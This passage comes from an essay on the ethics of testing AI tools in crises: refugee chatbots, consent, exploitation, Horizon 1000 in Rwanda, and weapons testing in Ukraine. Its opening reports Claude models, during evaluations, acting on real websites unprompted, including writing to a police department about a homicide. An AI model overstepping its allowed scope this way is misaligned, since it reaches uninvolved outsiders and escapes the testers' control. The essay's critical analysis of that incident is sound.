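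Tests can also reach outsiders nobody had considered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, none of them in a crisis, in which its Claude models acted on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model wrote to a local police department about a homicide, beginning its message with "I may have information regarding this case".

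Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. But the police had not agreed to take part in a test, and Anthropic could not have asked them because it had not planned to contact them. The remedy is containment rather than better consent forms, and IANS reports that Anthropic has restricted some types of internet access during testing. Containment would matter even more in a disaster, where a false report could send rescuers to an empty building while people are trapped elsewhere.

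### Community approval and a real alternative

Community approval can cover some of what individual consent misses. Local people may know that a clinic on the chatbot's list belongs to an armed group, or that women share their husbands' phones. They can also speak for neighbours who will never use the tool.

The sources disagree about whether a community's approval can replace individual consent. Thomson and colleagues write that leaders or elders can consent for everyone when a programme operates on a whole community. CIOMS says that a leader's permission may never substitute for an individual's consent. CIOMS has the better rule for a chatbot, which each person can accept or refuse. But no resident can opt out of a model that determines where water trucks go. Leaders can authorise such a model, but their approval shouldn't count as each resident's consent, and the agency still owes residents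 a way to complain and have mistakes corrected.

Leaders may also have interests of their own. CIOMS warns that they might use research to bring in services and so reassert their authority. It says researchers should seek out women's views when all the leaders are men, and the ethics committee should urge researchers to go elsewhere if a community is severely split over a study. SAFE AI would let communities have a system paused or stopped after launch, which protects people better than a single meeting beforehand.

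An alternative to the AI system does more for individual freedom than community approval does, because one person can use it without persuading anyone else. But it has to be good enough to choose, since a hotline that nobody answers doesn't make the chatbot optional. An agency can check this by comparing how long people wait for each service and whether they get the help they need. It can also look at how many people choose the human service, although a low number may mean that the chatbot is good.

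Keeping the hotline open alongside the chatbot costs money, and the agency may have wanted a chatbot to save money. During a pilot, it can control that cost by limiting enrolment. If its hotline staff could properly help 500 more people, it can offer the chatbot to 500 people, and all of them could refuse it and still get help.

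## Who bears the risks and who gets the benefits

Defenders of crisis testing often point to places where a refugee who refuses a chatbot has no human adviser to turn to. They argue that an imperfect tool is better than nothing, so trying it out cannot make anyone worse off.

### When the alternative is nothing

Chad shelters well over a million Sudanese refugees. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, set up mobile clinics with Chad's government to screen the refugees for tuberculosis, but the camps had no radiologists to interpret the results. In *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, Cullinan (2026) reports that Peter Sands, who runs the Fund, said that without AI "there is no alternative".

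The argument is very strong here. Without the software, nobody would interpret the scans. The supplier has done more for the refugees than any company that stayed away, so it seems perverse to criticise only the supplier. But Chad is an easy case, because WHO had recommended such software for tuberculosis screening in 2021, and a suspicious X-ray normally leads to a laboratory test.

People who call an untested tool "better than nothing" usually mean that it is better on average. Suppose 100 children in a camp are seriously ill, and without a chatbot 40 of their mothers would take them to a clinic. The chatbot persuades 38 of the other 60 mothers to go, but it wrongly tells 8 of the first 40 that their child can wait. Now 70 children reach a clinic instead of 40, but 8 are worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

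If the chatbot's errors are random, a defender can fairly reply that each child had a better chance with it, because nobody could have known which eight it would fail. But if all eight mothers speak a dialect the chatbot handles badly, their children had a worse chance from the start, and the other families' gains do not compensate those children.

Some tools are also worse than nothing on average, as the fluid boluses in the FEAST trial were.

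### Exploitation that benefits both sides

A test can leave everyone better off and still be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain. It mentions drug companies that test their products on poor people in developing countries as a possible example of exploitation. A poor patient may get better care in the trial than outside it, while the company takes nearly all the value.

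The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer wrote the best-known analysis of such deals. As Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Wertheimer considers a deal unfair if the two sides divide the gains differently than they would in a hypothetical competitive market. A driver stranded in a snowstorm who pays $1,000 for a tow gains from the deal, but she would have paid far less if there had been ten tow trucks on the road.

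Under Wertheimer's test, the fairness of a transaction doesn't depend on how rich or poor the two sides otherwise are. Ruth Sample, another philosopher, finds this too conservative. Refugees who badly need help might accept very little for their data, even in a competitive market. The market price would then be fair by Wertheimer's test, even though poverty has kept it low.

Wertheimer also examined the non-worseness claim. Suppose a company may permissibly leave a refugee camp alone. According to the claim, if it instead makes a deal that benefits both sides and that the refugees freely accept, this cannot be morally worse than staying away, even if the terms are unfair. *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* describes how the claim makes the rules for international trials look puzzling. Under these rules, sponsors have no duty to bring a trial to a poor country, even when people there would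 benefit considerably. But if they do, they must not exploit the participants, even if the participants would gain from it and agree to it.

One reply is that some organisations are not free to stay away. An aid agency exists to help the people in its camp and has accepted donors' money for that purpose, so it has no right to neglect them. It therefore can't excuse an unfair deal by saying that neglect would have been worse.

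Most software companies have no duty to offer their products to a particular refugee camp, but a company that chooses to do so can take on other duties, just as people who choose to have children must feed them. For example, a company that offers refugees a chatbot may have to drop a clause that lets it sell their messages, if dropping it costs the company almost nothing. The clause can be unacceptable even though the refugees might be better off accepting it than having no chatbot.

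The non-worseness claim also concerns single deals, while agencies and ethics committees make rules for many. Suppose ten companies would each offer a camp a deal worth $10,000 to the refugees. A rule requires deals worth at least $30,000, and four companies leave. The refugees now get $180,000 in total instead of $100,000. If eight companies leave, they get only $60,000. Let *b* be the value of a deal without the rule, *b′* its value with the rule, and *s* the share of companies that stay. The rule increases the total if

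$$s>\frac{b}{b'}$$

In this example, at least four of the ten companies must stay. Even then, the camps that lost their offers are worse off, so a strict rule harms people too. Anyone who proposes such a rule should have some evidence of how many companies would leave.

### The AZT trials

The same dispute divided medical researchers in the 1990s. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine (AZT) reduced the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25% to about 8%. Women had to start the drug during pregnancy, receive it through a drip in labour and then give it to the baby for six weeks, and they did not breastfeed. The drug cost about $800 for each mother and child, far more than most African health services could afford. Many African women also came to a clinic only late in pregnancy and had no safe substitute for breast milk.

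Researchers designed a short course of tablets for the last weeks of pregnancy and labour. They randomly assigned HIV-positive women in several poor countries to the short course or a placebo.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, called the placebo trials unethical in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1997. They counted 15 trials in developing countries in which some or all of the women got no antiretroviral drug, although researchers already knew of one that worked. In their view, researchers should have tested the short course against the long one to see whether it worked as well. They rejected the defence that no treatment was the local standard of care, arguing that the women went untreated because their governments could not afford the price drug companies had set, not because any doctor had judged them better off without treatment.

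Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two main US health research agencies involved, defended the trials in the same journal. They argued that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than no treatment, which was what women were getting, and by how much. A comparison with the long course might not have told them. If 12% of babies were infected after the short course and 8% after the long one, a country that didn't know its own rate without treatment could not tell whether 12% was an improvement. They also said that women in the placebo group were no worse off than if the trial had never happened, which is the "better than nothing" argument again.

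Trials in Thailand partly supported each side. In early 1998, a placebo-controlled trial of about 400 women found that the short course halved transmission, from about 19% to about 9%. Sponsors of similar trials then stopped using placebos. A separate trial of more than 1,400 women compared four lengths of treatment without a placebo. It found that the longest was clearly better than the shortest and about as good as those in between. Lurie and Wolfe were right that a useful trial without a placebo was possible, but this one needed over three times as many women as the placebo trial, and its results came about two years later.

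The Thai result removed the justification for placebos in these trials, because an affordable treatment now existed. It did not settle whether researchers should compare a new treatment with local care or with the best care anywhere. CIOMS had to revise its guidelines over this question, a process it completed in 2002, and recalls that "commentators took opposing sides". Under its current Guideline 5, a control group should generally receive an established effective treatment. Researchers may withhold that treatment only for compelling scientific reasons and when doing so adds no more than a minor increase above minimal risk. The risk that an untreated mother will pass HIV to her baby is far above that limit.

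The dispute was also about equipoise, genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. In *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, London distinguishes a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, evidence from one clinical setting counts in another only if the two are closely alike. A result from an American hospital then doesn't settle what is best in a village clinic, so a placebo may be acceptable there. London prefers a broader standard of similarity because the narrow one lets researchers take advantage of the mere fact that people are deprived.

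Others thought both sides were asking too little. *A new look at international research ethics* rejects the "best proved treatment" as an arbitrary standard and proposes one that aims to reduce global inequalities in health. The aim is worthy, but an ethics committee would struggle to use it to decide which treatment the control group should get.

### What to compare an AI system with

Suppose 10,000 people in a camp have urgent questions each month. An agency considering a chatbot for them could compare it with no service, a human service at the same cost, or the best AI system available.

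| Option | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| The chatbot on offer | 8,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| A human hotline for the same money | 2,910 | 90 | 7,000 |
| The best available system | 9,700 | 300 | 0 |

Let *w* be the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The chatbot is better than no service if

$$8{,}500-1{,}500w>0$$

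which is true when *w* is below about 5.7. It is better than the hotline if

$$8{,}500-1{,}500w>2{,}910-90w$$

which is true only when *w* is below about 4. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot is better than nothing but worse than the hotline. An agency that compared it only with nothing would choose the wrong service. For questions about opening hours, *w* is probably low and the chatbot wins. For questions about a child's breathing, it could easily be above 4.

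An agency spending its own money should compare an AI system with the best alternative that money could buy. Comparing it with no service is right only if nobody could have spent the money differently and no staff are available at any price, which seems to have been nearly true of radiologists in the Chad camps. No service is also a bad baseline when the agency itself has just closed the hotline.

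The comparison with the best available system applies mostly to the supplier. Lurie and Wolfe's point about prices is even stronger here, because in drug trials a different company often set the price of the alternative treatment, whereas an AI company that gives a camp its older model may also set the price of the newer one. It can't fairly claim that the better model is unaffordable if supplying it would cost little more. It does have a good reason to supply the older model if the better one needs connections or phones that the camp lacks.

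### A ledger for free access

Donations of AI are already happening. In July, the International Rescue Committee (2026) urged technology companies and philanthropists to pay for tools that connect refugees to health care, education and information. Anthropic has a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government that covers health, education and public services. The company will give government developers access to its Claude models, training, technical support and usage credits, according to Digital Watch's *Rwanda and Anthropic sign AI partnership*.

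Suppose a company gives an aid agency free access to its model for a year to run a health chatbot in a refugee camp, and is allowed to keep the conversations. The benefits and risks would probably be divided as follows.

| Item | Company | Agency | People in the camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gets real questions in a language it has little data for | May lose control of clients' messages | Supply the data and carry the privacy risk |
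| Better product | Can sell it anywhere | Benefits while the deal lasts | Benefit if they are still there |
| Reputation | Gains publicity | Pleases donors, or takes the blame | Gain nothing |
| Running costs | Pays for computing | Pays staff to check answers and update clinic lists | Spend time and phone credit |
| Access afterwards | Has a customer who would find it hard to switch | Pays full price or finds another supplier | Lose the service if the agency can't pay |
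| Errors | Often pays little, if the contract limits its liability | Faces complaints and lost trust | Suffer the injury or the delay |

Calling the access "free" can be misleading. Suppose, using invented prices, that it would normally cost $40,000 and the agency's staff check and correct 20,000 conversations. If the company would otherwise pay testers $3 for each conversation of that quality, it receives $60,000 worth of data in return for access worth $40,000. By Wertheimer's market test, the company should pay the agency another $20,000. But if the contract forbids the company to use the conversations, the deal is close to a gift, apart from the publicity and the chance of a future sale.

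The agency may have the most to lose when the free year ends, because by then its staff know the system and its other software depends on it. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic is becoming the backbone of Rwanda's government but who is accountable?* raises a similar concern about Rwanda, asking who would be accountable if Anthropic withdrew a model, changed its prices or handled data differently. Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future or its dependence?* quotes Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, who thinks the deal is about adoption, not local capacity, and amounts to "market capture". It also reports that the parties haven't shared the details of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

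### Three accounts of what a sponsor owes

Research ethics has three main accounts of what sponsors owe the communities that host their studies, and they would judge this deal differently.

The oldest is reasonable availability, which requires a sponsor to make a successful product available to the host community at a price it can afford. CIOMS's Guideline 2 still includes it. In the camp, the company would have to keep the chatbot available after the free year, free or at a price the agency can pay. This addresses the danger that people test a tool and then lose it. But it gives the community nothing if the chatbot fails, even though the company can learn a great deal from a failed test. The product is also hard to define when the company changes its model every few months. The agency would need the company to promise a service that performs at least as well in the camp's language, rather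 than a particular model.

Participants in a conference on research in developing countries proposed the "fair benefits" framework in *Science* in 2002 and expanded it in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2004. They objected that reasonable availability guarantees only one type of benefit, which may not be the one the community most wants. Under their framework, benefits can go to participants or the wider population, during the study or afterwards. The community decides whether the offer is fair, and can use a public record of earlier agreements to compare it with what other communities received.

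Refugees in a camp might prefer two more hotline workers to a second year of a chatbot. Those workers would be a fair benefit even if they had nothing to do with AI. A public record of deals would help agencies a lot, since each now negotiates without knowing what the others accepted.

Some proposed benefits may never appear. Bioethics Today's *The Potential for Infrastructure Benefits and the Responsiveness Requirement* notes that essentially no data show that hosting clinical trials improves local care. Trials can also divert resources from care and increase inequality between regions. An agency should be sceptical if a company counts "building local skills" as a benefit, unless the company names the people it will train and what they will be able to do without the company's help.

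Bargaining also favours the side that can walk away. In 2010, London and the philosopher Kevin Zollman compared the framework to an auction. If five camps want a chatbot and the company needs only one camp, each camp's agency has a reason to demand less than the others. The winning camp still gains, and its community may call the result fair, but the company keeps nearly all the value.

ICTworks' *Twenty finance ministers have leverage one does not* suggests that countries should negotiate with AI companies together and write audit, data and exit terms into every contract. It reports that Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected health data-sharing agreements linked to the United States, and that pressure from civil society got Kenya's agreement amended so that Kenyan law prevails. Ukraine also has leverage, because companies badly want the battlefield data it exchanges for technology. A single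 aid agency rarely has such leverage, but several agencies could set common terms.

In 2005, London set out his own human development approach, which bases the terms on justice rather than bargaining. He holds that people are entitled to institutions that can meet their basic needs, such as a working health system. He considers research in a poor community acceptable only if it helps those institutions meet needs they cannot yet meet, and he holds that sponsors share the duty to turn the results into lasting improvements.

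The company's deal could fail this standard even if the chatbot stayed free forever. If the agency dismissed its hotline staff and sent every health question to a foreign company's servers, the camp would become less able to look after its own people. The deal would do better if local clinics got the corrected answers and any version of the model adapted to the local language, and if their staff could run the service with another supplier. This is the most demanding of the three accounts, and a company might prefer to go elsewhere. London can reply that a company has no right to cheap access to deprived people, but if the company did go elsewhere, the people in the camp would still have no chatbot.

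London's approach is also hard to apply to refugees, because the institutions around them often belong to a government that would like them to leave. In *Linking international clinical research with stateless populations to justice in global health*, Pratt, Zion and colleagues (2014) ask what outside researchers owe stateless people. They use a framework called "research for health justice", which, like London's, is based on a theory of justice rather than on bargaining. In a camp, it would be reasonable for researchers to strengthen the clinics that refugees can use, whoever runs them, and to be careful about giving refugees' data to the host government.

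For a chatbot that adds to existing services, reasonable availability and a public contract might be enough. If the chatbot would replace a service, London's question should come first, because nobody can immediately rebuild a dismissed team when free access ends.

### Who pays for mistakes

These accounts contain little about the mother whose child reached a doctor two days late, but CIOMS Guideline 14 covers her case. Researchers and sponsors must make sure that anyone harmed by taking part in a study gets free treatment, and compensation for lost wages where appropriate, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. If a participant dies as a result, their dependants have a claim. Researchers may not ask participants to waive these rights.

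Under ordinary software terms, users often accept that the answers may be wrong and that the supplier isn't liable. Guideline 14 would not allow such a clause in a study. But the guideline covers only research, so a team can avoid both it and ethics review by calling its pilot a service.

The SAFE AI framework keeps responsibility with the agency that deploys the system. McElhinney and colleagues write that organisations remain responsible for obeying the law wherever they operate, and that the framework doesn't replace legal advice. They want contracts to specify who owns the data and how the agency can leave. They also want agencies to pay community members who help design a system, since unpaid work would shift another burden onto refugees.

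It makes sense for injured people to have a claim against the agency. They know who it is and where its office is, while they may never have heard of the company that makes the model. But an agency that pays for every error has effectively insured its supplier for free. The expected cost of harm is

$$C=n\,h\,c$$

where *n* is the number of conversations, *h* the rate of serious harm and *c* the average compensation. With 100,000 conversations, one serious harm in 5,000 and $2,000 for each, *C* is $40,000, which is as much as the free access was worth. The agency doesn't know *h* before the test, so it can't know whether the gift will save it money.

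The contract between the company and the agency should divide the cost of an error according to who could have prevented it. The company should pay if a new version of its model started giving dangerous advice, and the agency should pay if its staff forgot to remove a closed clinic from the list. A mother harmed by the error shouldn't have to wait while they argue over who is responsible. In Kano, 13 years passed between Pfizer's drug trial and its settlement with the state. The company and the agency could both pay into a fund before launch and compensate her from it before they settle the blame.

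Compensation only helps people who can show a link between the chatbot's answer and the harm. The agency has to keep a record of what the chatbot told each person, or at least let people keep their own copy, and someone independent has to judge the claims. Proof will often be impossible when the illness might have killed the patient anyway. A modest payment for any serious harm that followed a clearly wrong answer would sometimes go to people the chatbot hadn't harmed, but far fewer of its actual victims would go uncompensated.

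### Horizon 1000

All these questions apply to Horizon 1000, a large current programme. OpenAI announced it in January as a pilot with the Gates Foundation, a charity that works on global health and poverty (*Horizon 1000*, 2026). The partners are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and hope to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028. The programme starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, describes the sum as "up to" $50 million and the programme as country-led.

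The tools are meant to help health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates (2026) writes that they will also reach communities and people's homes. He says sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly 6 million health workers and that poor-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. In July he argued that letting rich countries have AI first "would be a great injustice", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

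His argument from injustice is a serious answer to critics who say that poor people should not be the first to try a technology, because making them wait for a tool that works is also unfair. But the argument holds only if the tool works in these clinics. The best evidence so far, from Penda Health in Nairobi, shows better notes and decisions but does not establish that patients' health improved.

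Patients in Rwanda would also probably receive some care without AI. Gates writes that at the current pace the country would need 180 years to get from one health worker per 1,000 people to the recommended four. Cullinan reports, in the same week, that Rwanda set out two years ago to quadruple its health workforce in four years and has almost done it. They are almost certainly describing different groups of workers. Rwanda also has more than 60,000 community health workers, who treat people in their own villages. A fair comparison would be with those workers and the extra training or staff that the money could buy.

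ICTworks calculates that the programme has $50,000 for each clinic. If a nurse cost $5,000 a year, this would pay for one nurse for ten years. But part of the $50 million is technology and technical support, which can't be used for salaries, and the launch announcements don't give the amount. If most of the $50 million is free use of OpenAI's models, much less than $50,000 per clinic could have gone to nurses instead. The split between cash and technology is therefore one of the most useful figures the partners could publish.

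The launch announcements by OpenAI and Gates are clear about the aims of Horizon 1000 but leave much of the ledger blank.

| Subject | What the partners have promised | What the launch announcements leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To learn "openly" and judge success by what improves care | The outcomes, the comparison group and who will publish the results |
| Data | Nothing specific | Where the models run, who sees patients' information, and who owns models adapted with it |
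| Continuity | To reach 1,000 clinics by 2028 | Who pays afterwards, and at what price |
| Errors | To support health workers, not replace them | Who compensates a patient whom bad advice has harmed |

ICTworks raises questions about data and continuity, and notes that OpenAI processes users' prompts in the United States by default. A health worker who types in a patient's symptoms may therefore be sending them abroad.

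The tools' safety could depend on which languages they work in. About 75% of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). In the same article, the head of a Rwandan AI company says tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". Many clinics in Africa also lack internet or even power, as Sands warned.

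Rwanda has already shown that it can test such a tool cautiously. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes a study that began enrolling Rwandan community health workers in July 2025. The fixed questions in their usual protocols limit the details these workers can collect, so they refer some patients unnecessarily and others too late. The study used shadow running, and Horizon 1000 could require the same in each new country and language before any clinic relies on the tool's advice.

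There is also money for better evidence. A month after Horizon 1000's launch, the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced $60 million, with the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, for locally led evaluations of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* explains that most existing evidence comes from rich countries, so governments elsewhere lack the information they need. The fund is larger than Horizon 1000, but Horizon 1000's launch announcements don't commit its clinics to such an evaluation.

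The rollout would make a randomised trial fairly easy. Africanews reports that more than 50 Rwandan clinics will go first, so the health ministry could stagger the rollout by drawing lots among clinics that are ready. Across 1,000 clinics, such a trial could look for the rarer outcomes that the Nairobi trial was too small to study. A Harvard bioethics fellow writing on allAfrica would judge the programme partly by whether the first clinics are in the districts with the worst staff shortages. The ministry could meet that test and still run the trial by choosing those districts first and drawing lots within them. The fellow supports the programme but wants it to be clear who is responsible when things go wrong, and wants a national group to vet the tools and monitor them in use.

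In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described Horizon 1000 as a plan and gave no results. Six months is too short to expect evidence about patients' health, but long enough to publish an evaluation plan and the main terms on data.

Continuing the service may be the hardest promise to keep. Africanews reports that the funding lasts two years, so it could run out around the time the programme is supposed to reach its last clinics. Gates believes Africans should have a free AI "health advisor", but his belief doesn't commit anyone to provide one. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that earlier technology projects in developing countries struggled once their first funding declined, and that nobody has tested whether AI can make up for lost aid. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI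 to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion on AI tools over two years, but that its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said the savings cannot replace the billions that governments have cut from global health.

Rwanda's government can still improve the terms, because the programme needs its clinics. Before opening the next group of clinics, the government could ask for a fixed price after 2028, ownership of any model adapted with Rwandan data, and a compensation fund for patients. OpenAI would probably agree to these more readily while it still wants to reach 1,000 clinics than after the clinics depend on it.

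## Whether a government can accept the risk for its people: weapons testing in Ukraine

Ukraine is under attack, and its government invites foreign companies to test military technology there, including AI, expecting help with its defence in return. Rwanda's government is also bargaining, over AI tools for its clinics, but Ukraine is the clearest case of a state in crisis accepting, on its people's behalf, the risks of testing.

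### Proving grounds and the front

Brave1, a state-backed organisation that supports Ukrainian defence technology, announced the "Test in Ukraine" programme in July 2025. Foreign makers of drones, ground robots, naval drones, electronic warfare equipment and military AI may apply. Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine* recommends the programme to firms that have a working prototype or product.

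According to the official announcement, Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, a company can run the test itself and deal directly with soldiers, or leave the test to Brave1 and receive a report with performance data and soldiers' comments. The programme also helps with import rules, data protection and the handling of wrecked equipment. Desmarais's *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* reports that Brave1 matches companies with Ukrainian manufacturers of similar products.

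Reports differ on where the tests happen. Desmarais writes that Brave1 would test prototypes on the battlefield. Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*, citing Reuters, also places the tests on the front line. But the programme's first trial, of a ground robot from the German firm Diehl, took place on a brigade's training ground.

Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) gives the clearest account of the testing programme. A company with a permit can have its product evaluated at a proving ground in near-combat conditions. Some companies also receive data from front-line use, but a product "tested in Ukraine" may never have been near the front. The Lithuanian agency also lists a route outside the programme, in which a company arranges for a military unit to use its product in real operations.

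By mid-August 2025, 45 companies had applied, according to DSEI's *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025). By May 2026, Business Insider reported hundreds of applicants and dozens of companies running tests, an unspecified number of them on the battlefield.

Companies can learn a lot from testing before combat. Occam, a British start-up, brought drone software that worked in early tests, but the European-made equipment carrying it was poorly suited to the front. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, and the software was installed on their drones before it went to the battlefield. Ukraine also has plenty of capacity for such tests. *One year of the Iron Range*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the state's proving-ground service completed more than 550 in its first year, some with simulated radio jamming.

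### Sharing the recordings

Companies can also test AI on recordings of the war, which puts nobody in new danger during the test. In January 2026, Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. It began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukrainian developers who pass a security check can use the images to train and test their models. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies had access by June.

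In March 2026, the government offered battlefield data to its allies as well. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the data include millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Avengers Labs, the platform that provides the data, has about five million labelled frames of infantry, tanks and drones.

Ukraine lets allies train AI models on its battlefield footage. Britain signed an agreement in August and then invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the images. Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April, according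 to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.

In return, Ukraine wants better AI for its own war. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises access to British universities, researchers and technology companies, a much vaguer commitment than five million images.

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that keeping the footage in Ukraine strengthens the government's position. Old images lose value, so partners keep needing new ones. CEPA, a policy institute, gives the example of Russian tanks with added cages and improvised armour, which a model trained on older pictures may not recognise. But Ukraine depends on its allies for support, so it cannot credibly threaten to withhold the footage from them.

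### The government's case

The government's main argument is self-defence. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister when Ukraine opened the data to allies, said, "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle." Russia has far more soldiers, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the Ukrainian military's central aim as replacing its soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems. By its account, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so a task that would take eight or nine drones needs only one or two.

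Speed is also part of the case for testing in Ukraine. Ukraine often updates its drones every three months, a deputy defence minister told Business Insider, while many Western firms spend so long on testing and review that their products risk being obsolete by the time they arrive. Fedorov also presents the data-sharing as a fair exchange, in which partners get data from a modern war and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner.

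The case for letting a government accept the risk for its people is very strong for drones that intercept Shaheds. Their target is an incoming machine, and the people living below benefit directly if the interceptor works. Debris can still fall on them, and the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a Shahed, but waiting for a perfect interceptor would leave them exposed to attack. Ukraine also does well by the standards for sharing the benefits of research, since its army gets the weapons and its factories build some of them.

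The same case does not automatically justify testing software that picks out people on the ground, where a mistake can kill a civilian. It is also a poor justification for a front-line test that a company wants mainly for marketing. An official at a British defence trade association told Rozouvan, in *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*, that firms will eventually have to explain why Ukraine isn't using their technology. A company might therefore want its product at the front even if tests at a proving ground could settle every technical question.

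### Whom the government can speak for

A state can order its soldiers to use a new weapon without asking for the consent that medical research requires. This authority comes from the need to defend the country, so it covers tests that could help with defense, but not obviously a test that mainly helps a foreign company's sales. Under the arrangement Ukrinform describes, the company gives some online training and waits for reports while soldiers try out its product. Those soldiers should at least know that the weapon is a prototype, and their commander should be able to reject it without losing other supplies.

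Civilians near the front share both the danger of the test weapons and the protection they provide. Their government has a better claim to decide for them than any company or aid agency, and van de Poel would accept approval by a democratically legitimate body in place of each person's consent. But when the programme began, Ukraine had held no national election since the 2022 invasion, because martial law forbids elections. A national government can also accept a risk that falls mostly on a few eastern villages. Even after approving the tests, it still has a duty to investigate when a test weapon hurts someone there and to compensate them.

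Ukrainians under Russian occupation have even less say in this testing, and civilians in Russia have none. Ukraine cannot consent for people on the other side of the front, so their protection must come from the laws of war. These require an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to take precautions against harming civilians.

The people in the recordings did not agree to their use either. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes footage of attacks on soldiers, including one who jumps to avoid a drone. Nobody could have asked him for consent, and an army at war has good reason to study such footage. Which other uses are acceptable is less clear. Delaying the footage's release protects Ukrainian units, but a family could still recognise a son in his last moments.

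The British agreement shows that such data can be used for purposes far from the original one. Its first project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The sensors will guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", and could later be used at prisons and railways. The announcement doesn't specify which Ukrainian data the project uses, and the data may include none of the combat footage. Still, Ukraine's right to defend itself against an invasion cannot justify watching protesters in Britain, so the British government needs to justify that use separately to the British public.

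Any consent Ukraine can give applies least to people in later wars. Digital State UA's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models* describes the prospect of "scaling proven solutions beyond Ukraine" with international partners. People living where those systems are next used will depend on what the Ukrainian tests actually proved.

### What "combat-proven" means

Companies in the programme can say that their products were tested in Ukraine and, in some cases, are "combat-proven". Combat can show whether a drone withstands jamming and bad weather, whether tired soldiers can operate it, and how often it reaches its target, all of which are hard to test elsewhere.

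Even the hit rates call for caution, because the CSIS study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Units did not receive the drones at random, so the better software may have gone to better crews or easier targets. CSIS also notes that the strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect a drone to land within a "reasonable radius". A strike close enough to disable a truck may still harm people in the house beside it.

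Wrong identifications are harder to observe than hits. According to Antoniuk, the defence ministry has said that systems trained on the Avengers data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. This figure measures how many real targets the software finds. It doesn't reveal how many of the things it marks as targets are something else, which depends heavily on where the software is used. Let *q* be the share of vehicles in an area that are military, *s* the share of those that the software marks as targets, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly marks. The share of its marks that are wrong is then

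$$\frac{f(1-q)}{sq+f(1-q)}$$

Suppose the software marks 70% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian vehicles as targets. On a stretch of front that most civilians have left, where 90% of vehicles are military, only about 0.3% of the marked vehicles would be civilian. In a city where 5% of vehicles are military, 35% of the marked vehicles would be civilian. A company could therefore sell software with an excellent record in Ukraine to an army fighting in a crowded city, where a much larger share of the same software's suggested targets would be civilian.

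Combat records also lack some of the most important evidence. If jamming cuts the radio link and the drone completes its attack alone, it may send back no picture of what it hit. Any harm it does to civilians is easily missed when shells are falling on the same village. Footage can also be mislabelled. If a drone operator mistook a farmer for a soldier and labelled him as one, a model trained on that image will learn the mistake, and a test on similarly labelled images will count it as correct.

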